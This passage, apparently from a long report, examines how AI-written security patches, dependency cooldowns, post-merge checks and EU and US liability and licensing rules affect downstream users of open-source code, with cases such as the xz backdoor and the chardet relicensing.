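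In one of the grading errors, the graders treated the Linux maintainers' first fix as the right answer, although it contained an off-by-one error (a count wrong by one) that the maintainers corrected in the next commit. Of the 783 patches for this flaw, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught 24 of them. This mistake made the models look better than they were. In the Chrome case, the graders also passed many patches that had only moved the flaw elsewhere. The true share of clean fixes may therefore be below 26%, though graders that were wrong so often may also have rejected some good patches.

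flyingpenguin also objects that the study had no human baseline, and the Linux maintainers' slip suggests that people would not have scored 100% either. The effect of good instructions is uncertain as well. The critique quotes a success rate of 65.0% with correct guidance from the original paper, while 1Password, which updated the research in October, now gives 31%. Both put the rate with wrong guidance at about 15%. In practice, a maintainer who misunderstands a flaw and passes that misunderstanding to a model will probably get a bad patch.

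The 26% figure is a poor estimate for AI patches in general because it includes results from misleading prompts and deliberately difficult flaws. The test also left out stronger models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*.

### Patches that pass every test

An independent study found a much higher success rate on easier tasks. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), a study by researchers at Georgia Tech, tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes caused by flaws planted in 24 open-source projects. For each crash, the agent received the input that caused it and had three attempts at a fix. The best combination repaired about 45 of the 63 correctly (71%) and the weakest about 36 (57%). An older Claude model had repaired 33 in the same test in 2025.

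The researchers went through all 630 patches by hand, so the result doesn't rest on a model's grades. Among the patches that compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash, between 20% and 40% were wrong, depending on the agent. They counted 145 such patches. The most common fault, in 55 of them, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. Another 38 treated the symptom, for instance by enlarging a block of memory that kept overflowing when the real error was in the calculation of its size. (Some patches had more than one fault.)

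AI models had less success in a smaller benchmark by a single developer, *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (giovannigatti, 2026). The best of five models fixed 50% of 20 real Python flaws across three kinds of instructions, and 60% when it could read the full public advisory. The models had at most 20 steps and couldn't run arbitrary commands, which probably limited their success. In one run, a model found the right file in JupyterHub, a tool for sharing programming notebooks, and tightened a security check that let too many requests through. Every ordinary test passed, but the model had removed the wrong exemption and left the one attackers could use.

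Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running the program instead of just reading the code, and to have experts do the final review. Rerunning the original attack is a good start, but it can miss other routes to the same flaw, as *P2Patch* (2026) shows. Its system keeps looking for new attacks on a patched program. In 41% of runs, the system produced a patch that blocked the known attack, then found another route to the flaw. A tool that stopped after the first blocked attack would have accepted those patches.

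Models repair flaws more reliably when there is one standard fix. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026), they did best on weak password storage and unsafe database queries, often at or near a perfect rate, probably because a well-known library function solves each problem. A patch that replaces an unsafe call with its standard safe version therefore deserves more trust than one that adds a new condition to a complicated login process, even if both pass the same tests.

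### When an incomplete fix closes the case

Downstream users seldom examine a patch. Their scanners check version numbers, so once a program uses the version listed as fixed, the alert disappears and somebody closes the ticket. If the patch is incomplete, the program is still vulnerable, but nobody is working on the problem. Programmers may also remove a stopgap, such as a setting that kept the dangerous feature switched off, which would leave the program less safe than before the update.

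Suppose the first fix for the date library had been an incomplete fix for a security flaw, and the maintainer had published a complete one 30 days later. With version ranges, the dentist's website gets the incomplete fix on day 10 and the complete one on day 40. With exact versions and the same delays, it gets them on days 110 and 140. Either way, the website runs for 30 days on a version that its programmers wrongly believe is safe. Faster updates shorten the total exposure, but they don't shorten this 30-day period unless someone also finds the fault in the first fix sooner. If everyone has stopped looking, the period could be much longer.

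People write incomplete fixes too. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines open-source vulnerabilities that needed several patches, including one from 2012. In one case the complete fix came 18 days late, and in another the first patch introduced a new vulnerability. A security release can also break things that worked, as rsync 3.4.3 did. AI mainly changes how many patches maintainers have to judge and how convincing a wrong one can look.

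Companies can make this worse by rewarding teams for closing alerts quickly. GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira told Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad* (2026) that customers using an earlier version of its automatic repair tool fixed their backlog of alerts at four times the rate of people working without it. But when asked which measure he would trust, he chose whether the code carries less high-risk exposure over time. GitHub's newer tool reruns its scanners and the project's tests on each patch, but a scanner that recognises only the original form of a flaw will still pass an incomplete fix. The number of open alerts can therefore fall even though some of the patches need further review.

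## Checks that can be added after the merge

After the maintainer in Ohio merged her date function, it could have gone through at least seven more checks before reaching the phone in Leeds, not counting the pharmacy's staged rollout.

| Check | Who acts | What they see | What it can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate release decision | Upstream maintainer | The finished package and any bug reports since the merge | Releases she didn't make, faults found since the merge | One more task per release |
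| Gate before publication | A scanner | The files in the package | Leaked files and passwords, known malware | False alarms |
| Distribution packaging | A packager at a Linux distribution | Changes since the last version, how the software builds | Crude malware, clashes with other packages | Long delays |
| Release cooldown | A rule set downstream | Only the release date | Malicious releases that others expose quickly | Late fixes |
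| Reviewed lockfile update | Downstream programmer | Version numbers, release notes, changed code | Changes that don't suit her own users | Hours of reading |
| Tests by dependents | Upstream project | Which programs fail only with the new version | Breakages that those programs test for | Computing time, false alarms |
| Permission limits | Whoever runs the program | The files and connections the code asks for | Theft and sabotage | Set-up work, broken features |

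Most of these checks are better at stopping attackers than at catching honest mistakes. Only the lockfile review and the dependents' tests had much chance of catching the wrong date.

### Publishing as a second decision

Some projects publish automatically whenever they merge, so approving a merge also approves a release. npm, which GitHub owns, now lets maintainers separate the two decisions. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a queue that holds a finished package, which nobody can install until a maintainer approves it with a second login step, such as a code from a phone. According to npm's documentation, projects can also use the queue for packages submitted by an automatic pipeline. An attacker who took over such a pipeline could then upload a bad release but couldn't make it available unless they had also captured the second login step.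 The security researcher Adnan Khan, quoted by InfoQ (2026), wants everyone who publishes on npm to turn on staged publishing.

A second decision helps with honest mistakes only if the maintainer has learned something since the merge. Bun's team had 98 days in which early users ran into faults. A maintainer who approves version 2.4.1 ten minutes after merging the code has learned nothing new about British dates.

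### Inspecting the finished package

A package can contain files that no reviewer saw in a pull request. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that included about 512,000 lines of the program's private source code. The code was in a *source map*, a debugging file that the build had produced as intended but that a packaging rule should have kept out of the release. Reviewers could not have found the file at the merge because the build had not made it yet.

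*VibeGuard* proposes a scanner of the same name that runs after a package is built and before it is published. The scanner checks for source maps, packaging rules that no longer match the project's files, passwords and keys in the code, risky dependency settings, and stray files such as debug logs. By default, it blocks publication if any finding is rated critical or high, or if more than five are rated medium.

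The test used eight small projects made for the purpose. One was clean, and the other seven had planted faults, including a replica of the Claude Code leak. Checking each project for five types of fault gave 40 combinations. The scanner detected the fault in all 17 combinations that had one and raised two false alarms among the other 23. It blocked the seven faulty projects and passed the clean one.

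The perfect detection rate is limited evidence because the paper's only author chose the fault types, wrote the scanner and planted the faults. One clean project is also too few to estimate how often the gate would block good releases. The scanner doesn't check what the code does, so it would have passed the date function.

False alarms matter even more when a check can block releases across a whole registry. OpenSourceMalware reports that in July 2026 npm began running an existing malware scan before publication instead of after. It also quotes an earlier warning that a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

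### Linux distributions and the xz backdoor

On npm or PyPI, a new release is available worldwide within seconds. In Linux distributions, a packager first prepares each new version for users. As *package managers need to cool down* (2026) explains, a new package enters a version of Debian called "unstable" and moves to "testing" after 2 to 10 days. Debian's stable version gets its updates through a separate process.

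The best-known test of this arrangement was an attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. The attack had nothing to do with AI. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust and became a maintainer too. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases with a hidden *backdoor*, code that would let its owner run commands on other people's servers through the program that handles remote logins.

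Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the problem to the compression library and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March, as Maric recounts. By then, test versions of Debian and Fedora had included the backdoored releases, but most stable distributions had not.

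The packagers' review didn't catch the backdoor, and several distributions built and shipped it in their test versions. According to *package managers need to cool down*, packagers tend to notice crude tricks such as a disguised script that downloads a program, but Jia Tan had hidden this one far better. Part of it was in the release archive but not in the project's Git repository, so someone reading the merged code would not have seen the whole attack. Users of stable distributions were protected instead by slow updates, which gave an early user time to find the problem by chance.

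### What a cooldown saves and costs

A release cooldown of d days gives language registries a similar delay, without the packager. If a release is malicious, the hope is that somebody exposes it and the registry removes it within that time. The drawback is that each security hole already fixed upstream stays open for d more days. For a group of programs that would otherwise update at once, the number of break-ins prevented per year is

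B × F(d) − V × d × r

where B is the number of malicious releases they would otherwise install, F(d) is the share of such releases exposed within d days, V is the number of security fixes they receive, and r is the chance that an attacker exploits a given unfixed hole on a given day.

Imagine 1,000 programs that would install 20 malicious releases a year between them and receive 30 security fixes each, so V is 30,000.

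| Wait | Malicious releases avoided | Extra break-ins if r is 1 in 100,000 | Extra break-ins if r is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 14 (70%) | 0.9 | 9 |
| 7 days | 16 (80%) | 2.1 | 21 |
| 21 days | 18 (90%) | 6.3 | 63 |

Only the 80% figure is based on real attacks (a count of ten, described below). At the lower risk, every wait is worthwhile, and seven days is slightly better than the others. At the higher risk, only the three-day wait does more good than harm. Each extra day adds the same amount of harm but usually catches fewer attacks than the day before.

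Tools can prevent many of these extra break-ins by exempting security fixes from the wait. GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, has done so since it adopted a default three-day wait for ordinary updates, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). If public advisories cover four fifths of the fixes, the seven-day wait at the higher risk causes about 4 extra break-ins instead of 21. The other fifth still arrive late because nothing marks them as security fixes.

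*Dependency cooldown considered harmful*, a blog post, is less favourable. It estimates from a simulation that an eight-day wait is worthwhile only if an attack does roughly 12,000 times as much harm as an exposed vulnerability. According to the post, this is far from true of most services outside areas such as payments. But the simulation includes extra exposure from delaying every fix, so exempting security updates would considerably weaken the case against waiting.

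A cooldown protects much less against honest mistakes. Datadog points out that accidentally insecure code would get past a cooldown of any length. Even when users find a fault quickly, the project usually publishes a repaired version and leaves the faulty one available. rsync took 19 days to repair version 3.4.3, so a user with a seven-day cooldown would have received both the faulty and repaired versions a week late and still had the faulty one for 19 days.

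The exemption for security fixes can make this worse. Version 3.4.3 was a security release, so it would have arrived immediately, while a repair without its own security advisory would have waited the full week. The user would have had the faulty version for 26 days. Developers of Dart's package manager have discussed skipping a version if a newer one follows shortly after it, which would help in such cases.

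### Support and evidence in 2026

Package managers have added cooldowns quickly. *package managers need to cool down* keeps a running survey:

| Package managers | Support for a cooldown |
|---|---|
| pnpm, Yarn, Bun and npm (JavaScript) | Yes, all added between September 2025 and February 2026 |
| uv, pip and Poetry (Python) | Yes |
| Bundler (Ruby) | Yes, since June 2026 |
| Hex (Elixir) | Yes |
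| Cargo (Rust) | Only as an experimental option |
| Go, Composer (PHP), NuGet (.NET), Dart | Still under discussion |
| Maven and Gradle (Java), Swift | The survey found no discussion |

In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot (9%) adopted a cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026, before GitHub made the wait automatic. Most set it to seven days. Many adopted it because an automatic checker had flagged that they didn't have one, which suggests that defaults affect adoption more than persuasion does.

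The figure of 80% comes from William Woodruff, who examined ten attacks on software dependencies and found that eight had a window of opportunity shorter than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. In one of its examples, from September 2025, an attacker tricked a maintainer into giving up his login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages. These versions were available for about two hours. Tassio (2026), a doctoral student who analysed how long malware on npm goes undetected, recommends waiting eight days.

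These counts leave out attacks that nobody has found, so the true share that a week's wait would stop is probably lower. The first bad xz release was public for 34 days before Freund disclosed the attack, so even the 21-day wait that the security company Snyk applies to its automatic upgrades would have been too short.

### If everybody waits

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait to install new releases depend on others getting hacked first. If a malicious release is usually discovered after two days of ordinary use, and nine in ten users start waiting, the remaining tenth might need about 20 days to discover it, and everyone with a seven-day cooldown would have installed it by then.

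Defenders of cooldowns reply that security companies scan new releases whether or not anybody installs them, and that some people will always want the newest version. Freund, for example, was running a test version of Debian. The essay itself says that automatic scanners are getting good and would benefit from more time.

The argument that checks can be added after the merge is fairly convincing for malware but weak for honest mistakes. For example, if software displays March 4 as 03/04, a scanner can't detect that a customer in Leeds will read it as 3 April. Someone has to notice the mistake while using the software, so if fewer people use it in the first week, the mistake will probably be found later.

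The essay proposes moving the wait to the registry, as Debian does. New releases would spend a few days in a public queue where scanners and volunteers could examine them, and nobody else could install them by accident. The registry could also notify maintainers of every release in the queue, alerting them to any they hadn't made. People who never configured a cooldown would get the same protection as those who did. But urgent fixes would need a way past the queue, and the registry would have to pay somebody to decide which fixes were urgent.

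### Reading updates and testing dependents

The pharmacy's programmer could have read the changes when she refreshed the lockfile, but reading all of them was unrealistic. If each of the thirty new versions changed 300 lines, reading all 9,000 would have taken 18 hours at 500 lines an hour. Reading only the date library's forty lines would have taken about five minutes. She knew her customers were British, so even a release note such as "now accepts dates with slashes" might have prompted her to try 03/04. This kind of review works best when the team decides in advance which few dependencies could seriously hurt its customers. Reviewers should also compare the published packages with the code in Git, because the two can differ, as they did with xz.

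Before publishing, the maintainer in Ohio could instead have tested her new version by running the tests of other projects that depend on it. The developers of the Rust programming language do this with a tool called Crater, which builds and tests a large part of the public code written in Rust with both the current compiler and the proposed one. If a program passes with the old compiler and fails with the new one, they investigate before release.

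Crater can find the unpromised behaviours that Hyrum's law describes without anyone having to guess them. It doesn't cover private code, and it detects a problem only if a program fails to build or fails one of its own tests. Some tests also fail at random. If each of 10,000 programs has a 1% chance of failing only in the second run for an unrelated reason, people would have to sort out about 100 false alarms. A volunteer can run a smaller version of this check on the twenty best-known programs that use her library. If one of those had a test for a British date, she would have found her mistake before anyone installed it.

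### Limiting what a dependency can do

A dependency can normally do anything that the program using it can do, so the date library could have read any customer data that the pharmacy's app could read. One way to reduce this risk is to block *install scripts*, commands that some packages run on a programmer's computer during installation. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* claims that this alone would have avoided most of the year's major attacks, including Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm. Blocking scripts would not have stopped the malicious versions of chalk, which did their damage after installation by changing cryptocurrency addresses inside web pages. Some legitimate packages also need their scripts to finish installing.

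npm has also added settings that restrict where dependencies may come from. According to InfoQ, its next major version will refuse by default to install them straight from Git repositories. Deno, a rival to Bun, goes further and blocks access to files and the network unless the user allows it, although the permission normally covers the whole program rather than a single dependency.

A date library that suddenly requested network access would look suspicious, but it needs no permission to return the wrong month. Permission limits therefore don't help with ordinary wrong answers.

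### When an AI does the installing

Coding agents now choose and install dependencies during other tasks, so a model may also make the downstream decision. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether assistants look at evidence of where software comes from. Shan fixed the plan, including the scoring rules, before the first trial. The test covered six research programs, each in nine versions. Some versions added a bill of materials, a signature, an attestation (signed build provenance) or a list of the project's official channels. Others had a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, or contradictory information about the project.

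In nine of 1,920 trials (0.5%), the assistant opened one of these files before deciding whether to install. All nine involved Claude Sonnet 5. The assistants never ran a command to check a signature or attestation, so they could not have noticed a forged one. A smaller test with three other models, including the more expensive Claude Fable 5, found one case in 194 trials. In half of the main trials, the assistant had to ask permission for each command, but a script always approved, so the study doesn't show what a careful person would have done.

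The trials were somewhat artificial. The assistants' only task was to install a copy of a project already on the computer, which may have looked trustworthy enough. The computer was offline, and most installations failed. A small model that usually finished in two steps made up 1,200 of the trials, and leaving it out raises the rate from 0.5% to 1.25%. The trials included no human comparison, and many programmers never check a signature either. The result is good evidence that these assistants don't check on their own, but it doesn't show how well they would check if told to.

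Checking attestations would not always have helped, because an attestation shows only where a package came from. ReversingLabs quotes a warning that malicious packages in an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, carried valid attestations.

Shan argues that the check should be part of the *harness*, the program that runs the model and carries out its commands. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus built such a check in *YUL* (2026), but for a different problem, the outdated package versions that models learned in training. When an agent tries to add a dependency, YUL looks it up in the registry. If the package doesn't exist or the agent's choice of version excludes the latest release, YUL blocks the change and gives the agent instructions for fixing it. It doesn't check signatures or look for malware.

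Two agents attempted 60 programming tasks, each three times with YUL and three times without. Without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs in which it added the expected dependency, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Both agents always chose outdated versions of GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for build pipelines. Excluding those runs, the rates fall to 10% and 22%. With YUL, the agents corrected 93% and 96% of their outdated choices. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's message as a possible attack because the message named versions newer than any in the model's training data.

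YUL requires the newest release, which a cooldown would block. When attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a popular npm package, in March 2026, YUL could have directed an agent that chose a safe older version to install a malicious one. YUL could avoid this by requiring the newest version that has been public for at least a week, with an exception for security fixes, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test that. As designed, YUL would have rejected version 2.4.0 of the date library on the day 2.4.1 came out and directed the agent to 2.4.1, which misreads British dates.

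## Who answers for merged AI code downstream

When every check misses a defect, someone has to repair it, and sometimes someone has to pay for the damage. Open-source projects' rules mostly make the person who submitted AI-written code responsible for it. Two EU laws put their main duties on the company that sells the finished product.

### Vouching for AI-written code

The Linux kernel accepts AI-written code if a person signs for it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that only humans can certify the *Developer Certificate of Origin*, the statement behind the "Signed-off-by" line. The submitter must review all of the code, check that its licence is compatible with the kernel's, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". A model may find a bug and write the fix, but it "must never send anything itself". The rule shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's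 *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

Signing the certificate commits a developer to less than "full responsibility" suggests. She states that she wrote the code or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's licence, and she accepts that her statement will stay on public record, but she doesn't promise that the code works. Her commitment is to the project, which can revert her patch or refuse the next one. The kernel's rule gives no remedy to the owner of a phone that crashes. Sasha Levin put his name to the patch that a model wrote for him, and it was still merged with a mistake in it.

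Some projects restrict or ban AI-written code. NetBSD, an operating system, treats it as "presumed to be tainted" and requires written approval before anyone commits it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code*. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, forbids contributions made with the help of AI tools, though its council may reconsider if a tool without copyright, ethical and quality problems appears. QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, asks contributors for the same certificate as Linux. Unlike Linux's developers, QEMU's concluded in 2025 that the legal status of a model's output is too unsettled for a contributor to certify it honestly.

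RedMonk's *generative ai policy landscape in open source* (2026) compares the policies of about 70 organisations. RedMonk found that most of these policies give priority to code quality and reviewers' time rather than copyright. Bans have spread from system software to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP, but even strict projects often make an exception for documentation.

A ban depends on contributors' honesty as much as the kernel's disclosure rule does. So does the signing rule, but it at least records the name of someone who can explain the code later.

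### Warranty disclaimers

Most open-source licences provide the code "as is". The MIT licence, one of the most popular, disclaims every warranty, including any that the code suits a particular purpose or respects other people's rights. It also frees the authors from liability for any claim or damages. The GPL, which covers Linux, has similar clauses.

A company that builds on a free library therefore usually has no claim against the maintainer when a merged change goes wrong. The company's customers never accepted the library's licence, so its disclaimer may not bind them. They would still have to convince a court that a volunteer owed a duty of care to strangers who received her code through several other programs, which is hard, especially if they lost only time or money. (Courts in many countries won't enforce a disclaimer against deliberate harm.)

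This seems reasonable for the volunteer, who earns nothing from the code and can't see where it goes. But it leaves the people who run the code with nobody to turn to unless the law makes someone else responsible.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026, and the main duties begin on 11 December 2027, as Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* sets out. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed since its adoption, but *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a notice from Ireland's cybersecurity centre (NCSC Ireland), still gave the same months on the day reporting began.

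Under Article 13, a manufacturer must exercise *due diligence* on third-party components, including free ones, so that they don't compromise the product's security. The Act's introduction suggests checking whether a component gets regular security updates, checking whether a public database lists flaws in it, or running further tests. A company has to run tests to find flaws like the missing address check in Cloudflare's library, which neither the library's update history nor a database would have revealed before the flaw was disclosed.

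The Act mostly doesn't cover volunteers, because it applies to software supplied commercially. A free library counts as commercial only if its maker monetises it, for instance by selling support for more than it costs to provide or by using the library to sell another service. Publishing regular releases doesn't make a project commercial, and neither does accepting donations without intending to make a profit. People who contribute code to a free project that isn't their responsibility also have no duties under the Act. It can still be hard to tell whether a particular project is commercial, and the Act requires the Commission to cover free software in its guidance. The Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels issues guidance to support businesses' implementation of EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

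*Open-source stewards* fall between the two groups. They are organisations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it going. Many foundations qualify, but a single volunteer doesn't, because a steward has to be a legal entity. A steward must have a documented security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities, and it must cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in the development. The *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists manufacturers as having to report now and stewards only "once applicable".

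### Liability for defective software

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with preventing and repairing security flaws. Compensation comes under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which member states have to write into their own law. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 onward, because the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the original "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

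The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover property or data used only for work, or purely financial losses. It also exempts free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a manufacturer who builds a component into a product is liable for damage that the component causes, and no contract can exclude this liability towards the injured person. A company that puts a volunteer's library into its product therefore can't use the library's "as is" terms to avoid liability to its customers.

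### A family's photographs and a volunteer's library

Suppose in 2028 a Dutch company starts selling a small storage device for family photographs. The device uses a free library to unpack compressed files. A model wrote one of the library's functions, which doesn't check the length of file names, and the volunteer who maintains the library read the function and merged it. An attacker uses the missing check to break into the devices and erase the photographs.

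| | The company | The volunteer | A foundation that acts as steward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the attack | Yes | No, but may do so voluntarily | To the extent that it helps develop the library |
| Fix the flaw | Yes, in its own product | No legal duty | Must have a policy for handling flaws |
| Pay the families | Yes | Not under the directive | Not if it supplies the library outside commerce |

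The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, details within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a remedy is available. It sends these to a national incident-response team and to ENISA through a single platform, and must also inform the affected customers. According to the law firm Freshfields, the duty to report starts only once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the owner's permission. If the company had found the flaw before anyone attacked it, the Act would have required the company to tell the library's maintainer and repair its own product.

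The company can't wait for the volunteer to make that repair. It must deal with flaws in its components throughout the product's support period, which is at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. If the company writes a fix, it has to share the code with the maintainer. She may then receive patches from several companies at once, and nothing in the Act helps her judge them.

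To get compensation, a family has to prove that the box was defective, that the photographs were lost, and that the defect caused the loss. The directive sometimes makes this easier. For example, a court must presume a defect if the box broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, and the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act could well count as such rules. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but it can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. The family can recover material losses, such as the cost of a data recovery service. Whether it is also compensated for the photographs' sentimental value depends on national law.

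The company would probably want to recover the money from the volunteer, but the directive doesn't make her liable, and her licence also disclaims liability. If it had bought the library from another business, it could have tried to recover the money from that business. The directive lets small and very small software companies prevent such claims with a contract in which the buyer waives that right.

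The rules on reporting, repair and compensation apply to the product and the businesses behind it, whether a person or a model wrote the function. A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. That defence would not apply here, even though a model wrote the code, because programmers have known about missing length checks for decades.

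It is less certain whether the model's maker could be liable. A recital in the directive, in the copy published by Lexaris, treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but also says that "mere source code" isn't a product. The storage box contains the function, not the model, so a claim against the model's maker looks weak. AI authorship might also matter indirectly. If the Dutch company knew that the library's maintainers merged agents' code without reading it, an authority could reasonably expect the company to have tested the library more thoroughly.

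Most of these rules don't cover the wrong prescription date. It isn't a security flaw, so the Cyber Resilience Act would not require anyone to report it. If the pharmacy sold its app in Ireland and a customer in Cork fell ill because the app gave her the wrong day, she might have a claim under the directive, but not if she had only wasted a bus fare. The woman in Leeds would have to rely on British law, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

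### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like either of these. Nearly every state has adopted the sales rules in the *Uniform Commercial Code*, which let a seller disclaim implied warranties with words such as "as is". Under those rules, however, excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unfair.

In the United States, product liability comes mainly from state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary from the American Law Institute, defines products as tangible things and other items that people distribute and use in a similar way. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let design-defect claims over the chatbot app Character.AI proceed, treating the app as a product. The *Restatement* imposes this liability on those in the business of selling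 or distributing products, so a volunteer would normally fall outside it, as in the EU. A family that lost only its photographs would probably have a harder case than in the Netherlands.

### chardet 7.0 and its licence

Code can also bring a legal problem that no test would find. The Python library chardet, which guesses a text's character encoding, has over 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a *copyleft* licence, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to keep it under the same terms. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) describes the licence as a grey area for corporate users. The licence also kept chardet out of Python's standard library.

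Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, had Claude rewrite it in five days. In 2026 he released the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which lets people use the code in closed products. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Pilgrim's objection that the maintainers "have no such right". Pilgrim argued that this was not a *clean-room* rewrite because the maintainers knew the original code well. In a clean-room rewrite, one team describes what a program does and another, which has never seen the code, writes the replacement. Pilgrim also argued that using a "fancy code generator" gave the maintainers no additional rights.

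Blanchard concedes much of this in *chardet rewrite controversy*. Claude's training data included chardet, and he knew the old code himself. He told Claude not to look at the old source, but after the new detection engine was finished, Claude's helper agents read all 567 lines of one central file. Git attributes 510 of those lines to Blanchard. He argues that a clean room is only one way to produce independent code, and that the legal test is whether protected material survived in the result.

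He compared the versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector. Versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 were 0.04% similar on average and 1.3% at most. The detection code had carried over unchanged from 5.2.0 to 6.0.0, yet those versions were only 3.3% similar on average, so a low average proves little by itself. Their maximum similarity was 80%, so the low maximum for 7.0.0 is stronger evidence that Claude didn't copy the text.

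A low score still doesn't settle whether the new version derives from the old one. Corbet points out that a Lisp translation of chardet would also score low, yet most people would call it a derived work. Blanchard's better answer is that the design changed. The old program ran many detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score, while the new one passes the text through twelve steps in sequence. A translation would have kept the old structure. Blanchard made this comparison himself, but he published the records of his sessions with Claude so that others can check it.

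Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, also saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to stay under the LGPL. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted, he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified protected material surviving from the earlier versions. His work on the licence gives his view some weight. But Blanchard acknowledges that no court has ruled on a rewrite with AI, and the dispute could turn out differently in another country.

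Corbet and Blanchard agree that a new name would have avoided most of the controversy. Blanchard kept the old one so that users would get the faster version automatically with their next update, but the unresolved legal question came with it. If a court sided with Pilgrim, a company that had shipped chardet 7 inside a closed product might have broken the LGPL without knowing about the dispute. Its bill of materials would have listed the MIT licence, whose disclaimer also covers this problem. Companies that only run chardet on their own servers have less to worry about, because the LGPL's main conditions apply when someone distributes the code.

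AI authorship matters more for copyright than for liability. Blanchard later moved chardet to 0BSD, a licence with almost no conditions, partly to avoid the question of whether anyone can own AI-written code. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't generally make a person the author of what a model produces. This hardly matters for a library under a permissive licence, since its users may do almost anything with the code anyway, but a copyleft project can't use copyright to enforce its terms on parts that nobody owns.
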